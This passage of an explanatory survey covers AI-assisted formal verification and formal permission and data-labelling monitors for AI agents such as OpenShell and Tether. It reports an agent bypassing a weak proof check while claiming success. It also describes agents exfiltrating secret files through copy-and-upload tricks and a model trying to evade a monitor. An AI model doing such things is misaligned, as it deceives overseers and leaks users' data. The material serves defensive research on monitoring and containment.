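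Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided most of the work of stating properties by using existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Each fuzz test includes a small program that passes an input to the library, so the property can be that this program never fails.

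EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude completed the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so the proofs need induction. Suppose a loop copies n bytes into a buffer with room for m bytes, and i counts the bytes copied so far. The loop writes to position i only while i < n. The invariant n ≤ m is enough to prove that every write stays inside the buffer, because i < n and n ≤ m imply i < m, and the loop changes neither n nor m. In machine code, the invariant must also specify where the program stores these numbers and that nothing overwrites them. Claude had to find an invariant, or an equivalent argument, for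 every loop that can run longer on longer inputs.

The resulting proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the same total, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines.

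Claude could not prove every target, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some that it failed on so that others can attempt them. The totals of 123 libraries and 239 test programs therefore include only successes and don't give a success rate. Some targets needed code changes before Claude could prove them. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

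The no-crash property is weak, because a library that returned the wrong output for every input could still satisfy it. Stating a stronger property requires a description of the correct output. For the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code, a published standard provided that description, and Claude proved that the code follows the standard.

The proofs also depend on a simplified model of the computer. In this model, each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and uses a small C library called musl. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a larger C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder that makes the proof. musl's string comparison function compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps, while the glibc version used on Leip's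 test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

Leip's team proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc. Their theorem assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

### Language models on seL4's theorems

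The agents that worked on Signal and the 123 libraries had to build whole proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a narrower task. The system was given theorems from the existing seL4 proof, without their human-written proofs, and had to write new ones. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in the FVEL benchmark, where earlier language models had proved only 88 of 1,077 (about 8%).

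The system builds a proof one step at a time. A small language model, trained on steps from existing seL4 proofs, suggests each step based on what remains to be proved. Isabelle carries out the step, and if Isabelle rejects it, the system applies a set of rules to try to repair it. Other tools look for counterexamples so that the search doesn't waste time on false statements. If the search still fails, an automatic tool called Sledgehammer looks through the library for useful facts and tries to finish the proof.

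One of the theorems concerns an operation that swaps two capabilities. In simplified form, it is:

{valid_objs ∧ both capabilities fit their new slots} cap_swap {valid_objs}

The formula in the first pair of braces holds before the operation, and the formula in the second holds afterwards. When the invariant valid_objs holds, the kernel's objects contain no dangling pointers, which are references to objects that no longer exist. The theorem is therefore the consecution condition for one invariant and one operation.

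The human proof has only three steps because people had already chosen the invariant, worked out what must be true of the two capabilities, and proved a lemma about storing a single capability. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the theorem. They misused a proof method specific to seL4 or relied on lemmas that don't exist. Both models are now well behind the best available, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models can do.

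The 77.6% figure comes from a benchmark in which every theorem was known to be true and provable with the available lemmas. The original seL4 developers often had neither advantage, because they were still working out the invariants, so the figure doesn't show that AI could have done 77.6% of their project. Some theorems are also very easy. In Selene, another benchmark made from seL4, nearly 40% have one-line proofs.

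He et al. found that their system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8% on average when they worked with it. This figure is probably a better guide to the system's practical value, but it still covers only the writing of proofs. AutoReal, another language-model prover for seL4, also starts from theorems that people have stated.

He and colleagues also tested their system on Code2Inv, a collection of loop invariant problems. They again turned known invariants into theorems for the system to prove, so it didn't have to find the invariants itself.

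### Invariants for distributed protocols

IC3Syn, from May 2026, finds invariants, a task that the seL4 provers leave to people. It works on distributed protocols, in which separate computers coordinate by sending messages.

A simple lock service shows what such an invariant looks like. A server owns a lock and can send it to any client that asks, and the client sends it back after use. The property to prove, that two clients never hold the lock at once, isn't inductive. If client A holds the lock while a message granting it to client B is on its way, the property is true, but it becomes false when the message arrives.

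The missing fact is that the lock is in only one place at a time: with the server, with a client or in a message. Every step moves the lock from one place to another, so the stronger statement is inductive. It applies to any number of clients, whereas a circuit model would need a fixed number.

Finding this invariant takes some thought, but it is proved only for the model. If the real network can deliver the same message twice, two clients may receive the lock. An algorithm that finds the invariant automatically can't detect this if the model's transition relation leaves out duplicate messages.

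### Which tasks became cheaper

| Result | Property | Model | Invariants | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | People, with an agent | Trusted description of AArch64 | Agents | Agents |
| 123 libraries (Anthropic) | Existing fuzz tests | Trusted description of RISC-V and Linux | Claude | Claude |
| seL4 theorems (He and colleagues) | People | People | People | Language model and Isabelle tools |

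AI agents save the most in writing the proofs that check an invariant. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust code. In that project, agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems. More than half of those lines belonged to proofs shorter than 100 lines, so the agents mostly worked on small problems.

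Finding invariants now takes less effort too, at least for ordinary programs. Three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, an AI system that built a new proof for the same library. People gave it descriptions of what the library's public functions should do and a fixed set of trusted facts, mostly about arithmetic. The system had to work out the intermediate facts itself, but its proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

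Modelling now takes less work, mainly because people can reuse models. One description of an instruction set works for every program compiled to that instruction set, and testing can reveal mistakes in the description. Existing fuzz tests make it just as easy to state that a program never crashes. They don't help with properties that nobody has written down, such as who should be allowed to read a particular file.

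### Mistakes that a proof checker can't catch

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with results from several benchmarks.

When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used distributed database, it produced something close to the general description in the paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. The model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, servers kept old votes alongside new ones, although the real code replaces the old votes. Nearly all the system models written by several leading language models were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code.

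Language models can also change a statement without warning. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a deliberately wrong argument that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A language model translated the argument into Lean and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion can be proved from an impossible assumption, just as any safety property can be proved for a system with no initial states.

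Such mistakes matter less when the aim is to find bugs, because a person can confirm each bug in the real program. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts that asked Claude to formalise a program. A proof that no bugs remain needs a much closer match between the model and the code. If a tool translates the code into the model by fixed rules, people can test or verify those rules once and rely on them for many programs.

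Even when a proof applies directly to the code, the specification can still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. One program used values in the wrong order when deriving a cryptographic key, yet it passed every proof obligation. Another encoded data correctly for only one of the parameter settings it was meant to support. In a third case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

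## Permission systems and sandboxes for AI agents

The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries cover compiled programs, which don't change between runs. An AI agent that types commands into a computer follows no fixed program, because it chooses each step as it goes. But the software around the agent can refuse some of its actions, and that software has exact rules. Two systems from 2026 prove facts about such rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell compares what different sets of permissions allow. Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, tracks where data came from and proves properties that hold over runs of any length.

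Neither kind of proof depends on the agent's aims or abilities. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) models the AI as an "unconstrained oracle" that may choose any action from a defined set, much as seL4's proof allows for any system call a program might make. The surrounding software must enforce its policy whatever the AI chooses. This guarantee covers only properties that people can state using the events, arguments and state in the formal model.

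### Permissions as a formula

NVIDIA (2026) describes OpenShell as an open-source runtime that treats agents as untrusted. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against a policy. A single text file contains all of a sandbox's permissions, with no hidden defaults, according to NVIDIA's *open source agent runtime security policies compliance review* (2026). A tool that translates this file into logic therefore has the whole policy as its input.

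Suppose a policy lets curl, a program for transferring data, send POST requests to api.github.com. In simplified form, it allows a request r when this formula is true:

Old(r) = (program is curl) ∧ (host is api.github.com) ∧ (port is 443) ∧ (method is POST)

A policy with several rules joins such formulas with "or", and a rule that forbids something adds an "and not".

Now suppose the agent asks for access to every host whose name ends in ".github.com". The formula New(r) is the same except for the condition on the host. To find out whether the new policy allows anything that the old one did not, we ask an SMT solver for a request that satisfies:

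New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r)

Here the solver might return a POST request from curl to uploads.github.com, and a reviewer can decide whether that is acceptable. If the solver shows that no such request exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. The query covers every possible request at once, and its length depends on the number of rules in the two policies.

In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) calls this a containment query and runs it with Z3, the solver that Hyperkernel's developers used. Watson presents the prover as a successor to work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which proved facts about the policies that control its virtual machines, user permissions and storage. AWS's tool Zelkova, for example, translates access policies into formulas and can determine whether a storage policy allows public access. The same question is more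 pressing for agents because an agent may request new permissions many times during one task.

OpenShell's prover can also check a policy against a fixed ceiling set by an organisation. This gives a simple inductive invariant over policy changes, namely that the current policy allows nothing above the ceiling. If the first policy passes the check, and OpenShell adopts each new policy only after it passes too, the invariant holds after any number of changes.

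*feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026) proposed an early version of the prover that answers two broader questions about a policy. The first is whether the agent can write somewhere it was meant to have read-only access. The second is whether data can leave the sandbox, which the prover checks by looking for a route from files the agent can read to a channel it can send data through. Many useful agents need both readable files and such a channel, so the answer to the second question will often be yes.

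In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed. One reason was that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine how two policies compare. Another was that Cedar offers a route to temporal policies, in which a decision can depend on earlier actions.

### Data that moves between files

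*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why earlier actions matter. A company wants an agent to read a sensitive inventory file and upload harmless status reports to api.github.com, but never to upload the inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the same file again, which now contains the inventory.

The two uploads use the same program, file name and host, so a rule that checks only these details can't allow the first and refuse the second. Sistla and colleagues wrote policies for this example in OpenShell's format and in Cedar, and each policy allowed both uploads.

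A monitor could instead keep a log of past actions and search it before each upload. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026, does this, but its rules need a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions that might connect the inventory to the uploaded file. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to five copies, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 patterns. A single rule could block the upload of every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

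Labeling each file makes the rule much shorter. If every copy keeps the original's label, a monitor only has to check the label of the file the agent wants to upload, however many copies came before it.

### An invariant for secret data

Consider a small system of files and processes. Each file or process x has a label L(x), which is 1 for secret and 0 for public. E(p) is 1 if process p has an open external connection. The invariant is that no process with a secret label has such a connection:

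for every process p: L(p) = 0 or E(p) = 0

We want to prove that no secret data leaves the system. Let H(x) be 1 if x really contains secret data, and let "leaked" change from 0 to 1 if any secret data leaves. Both variables exist only for the proof, and the monitor can't observe them.

| Action | Allowed if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| p reads file f | L(f) = 0 or E(p) = 0 | L(p) becomes max(L(p), L(f)); H(p) becomes max(H(p), H(f)) |
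| copy file f to g | always | L(g) becomes L(f); H(g) becomes H(f) |
| p connects | L(p) = 0 | E(p) becomes 1 |
| p sends its data | E(p) = 1 | leaked becomes max(leaked, H(p)) |

The property "leaked = 0" is not inductive. If a process contains secret data and has an open connection, its next send makes the property false. The invariant about labels rules this state out only if the process has the right label, so we also need to know that labels never understate what something contains:

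for every file or process x: H(x) ≤ L(x)

The three statements together are inductive:

- When a process reads a public file, its label doesn't change. It can read a secret file only if it has no connection, and reading doesn't open one. In both cases the first statement still holds. The label and the data combine in the same way, so the process's label still covers its contents.
- Copying a file changes no process or connection. The new file has the same contents and label as the original, so the label is still correct.
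- A process can connect only if its label is public, which is what the first statement requires.
- A process that sends data has an open connection, so its label is public. Its label covers its contents, so it contains no secret data, and "leaked" stays at 0.

The action "copy" shows why the statement about labels is needed. Suppose copying changed the contents of g but not its label. The first statement would still be inductive, because it mentions only processes and connections, and a proof checker would accept its proof. But the labels would no longer describe the data, so the proof would guarantee little about the data.

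Each step of the argument involves at most one process and two files, so it is the same for ten files as for ten million. A real system would also need actions for writing to files, starting processes and passing data between them, and each would need its own check. Initiation depends on people, who have to label every secret file correctly before the agent starts.

### Tether's state and actions

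Tether uses the same idea but doesn't track open connections. It checks labels each time the agent tries to send something. Its security state has three parts:

- The context label, c, covers everything the agent has seen, including text in its working memory.
- The privilege level is either User or Admin.
- The label map, L, gives a label to each file and network host. Attributes such as a file's size and location have labels of their own.

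In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, each label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted, depending on where the data came from). The maximum of two labels takes the more restrictive value of each component. For example, the maximum of (Sensitive, Trusted) and (Public, Untrusted) is (Sensitive, Untrusted).

Eleven abstract actions can change this state. For file contents, their effects are as follows.

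| Action | Effect on the security state |
|---|---|
| Read file r | c becomes max(c, L(r)) |
| Receive data from host h | c becomes max(c, L(h)) |
| Write to r | L(r) becomes max(L(r), c) |
| Create r | L(r) becomes c |
| Delete r | L(r) becomes the lowest label |
| Copy s to d | L(d) becomes L(s) |
| Combine several files into d | L(d) becomes the maximum of their labels |
| Download from h into d | L(d) becomes L(h) |
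| Send data, or upload a file | none |
| Raise privileges | the privilege level changes |

When the agent copies, combines or downloads files, the new label also includes any label on the destination folder's location.

The context label never goes down. Once the agent has read Sensitive data, the policy stops it from sending anything to an outside host for the rest of the run. The agent can copy a sensitive file and still use the internet, because copying doesn't show it the contents and so doesn't change the label.

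The text of a command may not show which of these actions it performs, because even a short command can run a script that reads and writes many files. To find out, Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the filesystem and records its system calls, while a local proxy holds its network requests. A component called Isolate translates the record into abstract actions. If the policy allows these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

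In the inventory example, the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. Tether would still let the agent upload a different report copied from a public template.

### What Lean checks

Tether uses a small policy language embedded in Lean. The prototype runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, so it doesn't need a proof that a separate implementation refines the specification, as seL4 did.

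Sistla and colleagues proved four theorems that apply to every policy. An added permissive rule can't override a rule that denies an action. If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can allow what the second denies. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of their own policy, which has 24 rules. Apart from listed exceptions, these hold after any sequence of allowed actions:

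- If the agent starts without Secret data, none ever enters its context.
- Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't raise its privileges.
- Once it has seen such data, it also can't change protected files.
- The agent can't change protected system files that its task doesn't require it to edit.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data goes only to local hosts and the application's own services.
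- No data goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If the task has a list of approved hosts, the agent can communicate only with those, local hosts and the application's services.

The proof of the first property starts from the invariant that the confidentiality of c is at most Sensitive. Only two actions can raise c, reading a file and receiving data from a host, and the policy denies both if the data is Secret. The maximum of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so every allowed action preserves the invariant.

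This argument is only about labels, but the theorem also covers the data itself. Sistla and colleagues define, without mentioning labels, what it means for data to flow into the agent's context, then prove that no data labelled Secret at the start does so. This plays the same role as H(x) ≤ L(x) in the smaller system.

Not all seven properties need induction. The policy's rules deny every upload to a blocklisted host regardless of what happened before, so checking each action on its own, as OpenShell does, would be enough for that property.

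A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. If a proof fails, the model can look for a sequence of actions that breaks the property, and Lean can check the sequence too.

### Tests on coding agents

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do system administration and software engineering. In some runs the agent did only its main task, while in others it also carried out a harmful side task. They tested Auto Mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

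| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

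The comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues kept only runs in which Tether could model every action. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require judging what some content means, which no formal monitor can do. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it doesn't model what happens inside them. If these two groups and the runs in the table make up all of each benchmark, the perfect score applies to about 36% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% of LinuxArena.

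The rate of false alarms may also be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues used a language model to refine the policy repeatedly, testing each version on benchmark runs to see where it blocked too much. However, they consider many of the 74 false alarms reasonable. In 50 cases the agent tried to edit a protected file that its task didn't require it to change, and in seven it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened sensitive files, whether or not the agent used their contents.

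Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with Tether's overall rate of 4.7% would block more than 45 harmless runs for each harmful one.

### Modelled, inferred and absent state

| | What it includes | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled exactly | Permissions, labels, privilege level, policy rules | Solver results or Lean proofs |
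| Inferred | Which files a command read or changed, and where it sent data | Isolate, which has no proof |
| Absent | What content means, and what remote services and people do | Nothing in the proofs |

Files belong partly in the first row and partly in the last, because Tether models a file's name and labels exactly but not its contents. OpenShell's prover also models permissions exactly, but the supervisor and sandbox have to enforce them correctly.

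Isolate connects Tether's theorems to the real computer. System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the first file affected the second. Isolate treats the second as affected, which is cautious but causes some false alarms. If Isolate missed an action, however, a label could be too low, and the theorems would describe a state different from the real one.

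Sistla and colleagues looked for such mistakes with fuzz testing. They generated workflows whose correct abstract actions they knew, carried out the workflows with randomly chosen commands, and compared Isolate's results with the correct actions. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps. This is good evidence about the attempts the model made, but it isn't a proof about all commands.

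Isolate's prototype could read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in the experiments, and its method of recording system calls is slow. Users also have to trust the operating system's kernel, the proxy, the filesystem layer and Lean's compiler.

Tether analyzes one run at a time, so it can't prove that secret data has no influence on what an outsider observes. That would require comparing two runs with different secrets, as the timing proofs for BOOM and seL4's confidentiality proof do.

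Tether's model does not represent whether code in a permitted file is harmful or whether a message is misleading. It represents a remote service only as a name with a label that someone chose in advance. Under its transition rules, sending a message does not change the security state, even though a person who reads the message may then change a password or make a payment.

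## Whether size or structure limits the proofs

Tether keeps a label for every file, so its security state can have millions of variables, but the proof that Secret data stays out of the agent's context starts from an invariant about one label. BOOM is also large, with more than 500,000 state bits in one copy of the processor, according to *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023). Leaving out complex parts such as the reorder buffer and caches reduced the paper's model of two copies to 46,958 bits. With added invariants to exclude false counterexamples, each timing proof took about five seconds.

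The table compares these two systems with others from the earlier sections.

| System | State variables | Invariant and its language | Who found it | What the designers gave up | What defeats the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ring | 1,000 bits | 1,000 clauses of two literals | IC3 | Nothing | Nothing at this size |
| Adder with two orders | 384 bits, for 64-bit registers | One equation in arithmetic, or up to about 131,000 clauses over bits | People, from the source code | Nothing | Searches that settle on very long clauses |
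| Hash register | 256 bits | Probably a short list of values | Nobody | Nothing | Inverting SHA-256 |
| PicoRV32 | Not reported | 2 to 44 helper invariants per check, at the level of the source code | A language model | Real multiplication and division | Bit-level formulas for 32-bit multiplication |
| BOOM | Over 500,000 bits per copy | Facts about two copies, mostly with under five literals | Model checkers, after people simplified some modules | Some instructions and some speed | Long facts that link different parts |
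| seL4 | Grows with the machine's memory | About 155 invariants in Isabelle | People | Faster response to interrupts | Several cores, timing leaks |
| Signal's code | Registers and memory of an Arm program | Part of 6.5 million lines of Lean | AI agents | Coverage of key generation | Quantum attackers, in the computational proofs |
| OpenShell | One policy of any length | "Nothing above the ceiling", as a formula for an SMT solver | People | Any permission above the ceiling | Secrets copied between files |
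| Tether | A label per file and host, and two variables for the agent | "The context is at most Sensitive", in Lean | A language model | Sending data out after reading sensitive files | What content means, background processes |

### The case for structure

Two groups working on decision diagrams have argued directly that structure matters more than the number of states. Burch and colleagues wrote in 1992 that a state space is often much less complex than its number of states suggests, although diagrams don't prevent state explosion in every case. Chan, Anderson and colleagues went further in *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts* (2001), writing that "the sheer number of reachable states is no longer the obstacle". The obstacle was the size of the diagrams, which depends on the system's structure. Neither group was writing about kernels or permission systems, so extending the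 claim to the whole table is an inference from the cases.

Chan and colleagues also came close to a controlled test of the claim. They checked models of two aircraft systems, one for avoiding collisions and one for distributing electrical power. Each model consists of small state machines that run in parallel and send each other events. An outside event makes some machines change state, which produces further events, so the model responds in a series of small steps. Chan and colleagues added a counter that numbers these steps and takes over synchronising the machines. The counter increased the number of state variables, reachable states and search iterations, but the checks needed substantially less time and memory.

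Extra variables for the carries also shortened the "no overflow" condition for sums. rIC3 solved fewer problems overall when it could use internal signals, so adding variables doesn't always help. But because it sometimes does, the number of state variables can't be what sets the limit.

The reverse comparison keeps the design the same and changes the task. Conventional tools settled some checks on PicoRV32 but failed on others, and CIll also failed on the processor's real multiplication.

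Comparisons between systems also suggest that structure limits the proofs more than size does. The million-bit shift register has an invariant that a solver can check one clause at a time, while nobody knows how to prove the corresponding property of a 256-bit hash register. With unbounded integers, two variables are enough to make safety undecidable.

The language of the invariant seems to matter in fewer cases than the adder example suggests. Su and colleagues report that rIC3 was also the best tool on competition problems stated in whole words, even though it first translated them into single bits. Many designs evidently keep enough regularity after translation for clauses to work.

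### Where size still matters

Size affects how much computation each query takes. According to *IC3-Evolve*, IC3 spends most of its running time on two kinds of SAT query: searches for a state's predecessors and tests of whether a clause is relatively inductive. Both contain a copy of the transition relation, which gets longer as the circuit grows. Solvers such as GipSAT can skip the parts of the relation that are irrelevant to a query, but identifying those parts also takes computation.

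We can think of a search's total time as the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query. Size mainly raises the time per query. Structure affects both the number of queries and the time each takes, because it determines how many facts the search must find and how hard each is to check. A search can need exponentially many queries on the small circuits that Feldman, Immerman and colleagues constructed, so it can take too long even if each query is fast.

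A larger processor can take much longer to verify even when its organisation stays the same. In *H-Houdini*, the proof of safe instructions took about 29 times as long for the Mega version of BOOM as for the Small one. A kernel proof also gets longer with each new operation, because the operation has to preserve every existing invariant.

The main evidence that size limits the proofs is the correlation Hu and colleagues found between solving time and the number of gates. They also found that few benchmarks were of medium difficulty. On most, Pono, another model checker, either finished within ten minutes or was still unfinished after an hour. Structure could explain this gap, because a search that can't find an invariant never finishes, but so could size, because a running time that grows exponentially with size goes from minutes to days over a small range of sizes.

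### Grids and formulas

For some methods, the number of state variables does set the limit. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a robot or aircraft could enter a dangerous region, or from which it can reach a target, despite the worst possible disturbances. The standard programs store a value at every point of a grid over the state space, so with M points per axis and n state variables, they store M^n values.

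With 100 cells per axis, a six-dimensional grid has 10^12 cells. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works out the cost for 101 points per axis. Two dimensions need 10,201 points, four need more than 10^8 and six need more than 10^12. At eight bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes up about 8.5 terabytes for a single moment in time. A robot arm with six joints has at least 12 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need about 10^24 points. If the program also tries M_u settings for each of m controls at each of N moments, the work grows to

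N × M^n × M_u^m

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that the method is intractable in most cases when applied directly. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes that "high" dimension here means more than five.

The grid's size depends only on the number of variables and the spacing of the points, so it is the same for a regular system as for a chaotic one. Listing the states of a circuit has the same weakness, because the list is a grid with two points per axis. For the 1,000-bit token ring, that grid has 2^1000 points, while the invariant has 1,000 clauses.

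A formula can be much smaller because it states a relationship between variables instead of recording a value for each combination. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller, is a good example. It applies when the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls, and the cost of each step is quadratic. The total future cost from a state x is then

V(x) = xᵀPx

where P is a symmetric n × n matrix. It has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so six state variables need 21 numbers and twelve need 78.

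This formula also gives an inductive invariant. Each step uses up some of the future cost and no step has a negative cost, so V never increases under the controller. If V(x) ≤ c at the start, it stays true after every step. If every state with V(x) ≤ c is safe, the system then stays safe for runs of any length, as long as the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system.

Some continuous systems have no such formula. Obstacles and limits on the controls can make V too irregular to write down briefly. Engineers still use grids for these systems when they have only a few dimensions, because a grid can approximate V without anyone guessing its form.

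Structure can also reduce the size of the grids. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) studies systems made of parts that don't influence each other. It solves each part separately and reconstructs the exact solution for the whole. If six variables split into three independent pairs, three grids with 10,201 points each replace one with more than 10^12. The 2018 classification method instead relies on the controls entering the equations linearly. It replaces the table with a set of classifiers whose number doesn't depend on the dimension, but its answer is approximate.

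### Whether "structure" is circular

The definition of structure requires a short invariant that a program can feasibly check, so structure makes a proof possible by definition. The claim that the number of state variables doesn't determine whether a proof is possible is not circular, because the cases could have contradicted it. But to show that structure explains success, people need a way to measure structure before they have a proof.

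Cut-width is one such measure. Prasad, Chong and Keutzer (1999), in *Why is ATPG easy?*, used it to explain why chip makers can quickly generate tests for manufacturing faults. A test is an input that makes a circuit with one wire stuck at 0 or 1 give a different output from a working circuit. Finding one is NP-complete in general. Yet of 11,000 such problems from standard benchmark circuits, some with over 15,000 variables, a solver finished more than 90% in under a hundredth of a second each.

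To find the cut-width, we place the gates and inputs in a line and count the wires that cross each gap. The largest count, for the best possible ordering, is the cut-width W. Once a solver has set every variable to the left of a gap, those choices can affect the right-hand side only through the wires that cross it. Prasad and colleagues prove that a simple backtracking solver, which remembers the subproblems it has already ruled out, needs time at most proportional to

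n × 2^(2kW)

where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of gates that one wire feeds. The number of variables is outside the exponent. If W grows only with the logarithm of n, the time is polynomial.

In a simple adder, one carry passes from each position to the next, so the cut-width stays constant as the numbers get longer. A standard multiplier is a square array of small adders, and its cut-width grows with the length of the numbers. The bound therefore gives no assurance for multipliers, which is consistent with CIll's failure on real multiplication. Burch and colleagues' warning about multiplication concerned decision diagrams, but it also applies to this very different method.

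But cut-width bounds the work needed for a single query, while a safety proof must cover runs of any length. In *Treewidth in Verification*, Ferrara, Pan and Vardi (2005) studied a related measure, treewidth, which describes how close a network is to a tree. They consider it realistic to assume low treewidth in the connections between a system's components, because physical constraints limit the wiring. But they show that verification can remain hard even then. The useful properties of a formula with low treewidth can disappear when a tool unrolls the system or eliminates variables.

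Narrow wiring can make each step easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee a short invariant. Suppose each cell in a row of memory cells updates based only on its own contents and those of its two neighbours, and one cell holds a marker for where a program is currently working. The number of wires between adjacent cells stays fixed however long the row is. But the row can run any program that fits in its memory, so deciding whether it is safe is PSPACE-complete.

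Narrow wiring isn't necessary for speed either. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) notes that modern SAT solvers handle industrial formulas efficiently, even though these often have large treewidth. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) finds problems with other explanations. One explanation is that a formula has a small "backdoor", a set of variables that makes the rest easy once the solver has set them. But industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and backdoor size correlates only weakly with solving time. Another explanation is that the variables form loosely connected clusters. This structure correlates with solver performance, but there are strong counterexamples. Measuring clusters within clusters predicts solving time better, though the theory behind it needs unrealistic assumptions.

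Combining many measures may work better than using one. *AutoPDR* (2026) trains a neural network on competition circuits from 2007 to 2024 to predict how long PDR will take on a circuit with given settings. The network uses only features available before the run. However, its predictions are meant for choosing good settings, so even accurate ones don't separate the effect of structure from that of size.

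### How many facts depend on each other

Other measures describe the invariant itself. In *Induction Duality*, Padon, Wilcox and colleagues (2022) define induction width as the number of facts a proof must establish together. They compare two loops in which the variables a, b and c start at 0 and the aim is to prove that a is never negative.

First loop: a' = a + b, b' = b + c, c' = c + 1

Second loop: a' = a + b, b' = b + c, c' = c + a + 1

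Both loops have the same invariant, that none of the variables is negative. In the first loop, c ≥ 0 is inductive by itself. It then helps prove b ≥ 0, which helps prove a ≥ 0, so the induction width is 1. In the second loop, c also depends on a. The three facts now depend on each other in a circle, so the proof has to establish them all at once and the width is 3. In general, the width for a given set of facts is the size of the largest group in which every fact depends on every other, directly or indirectly.

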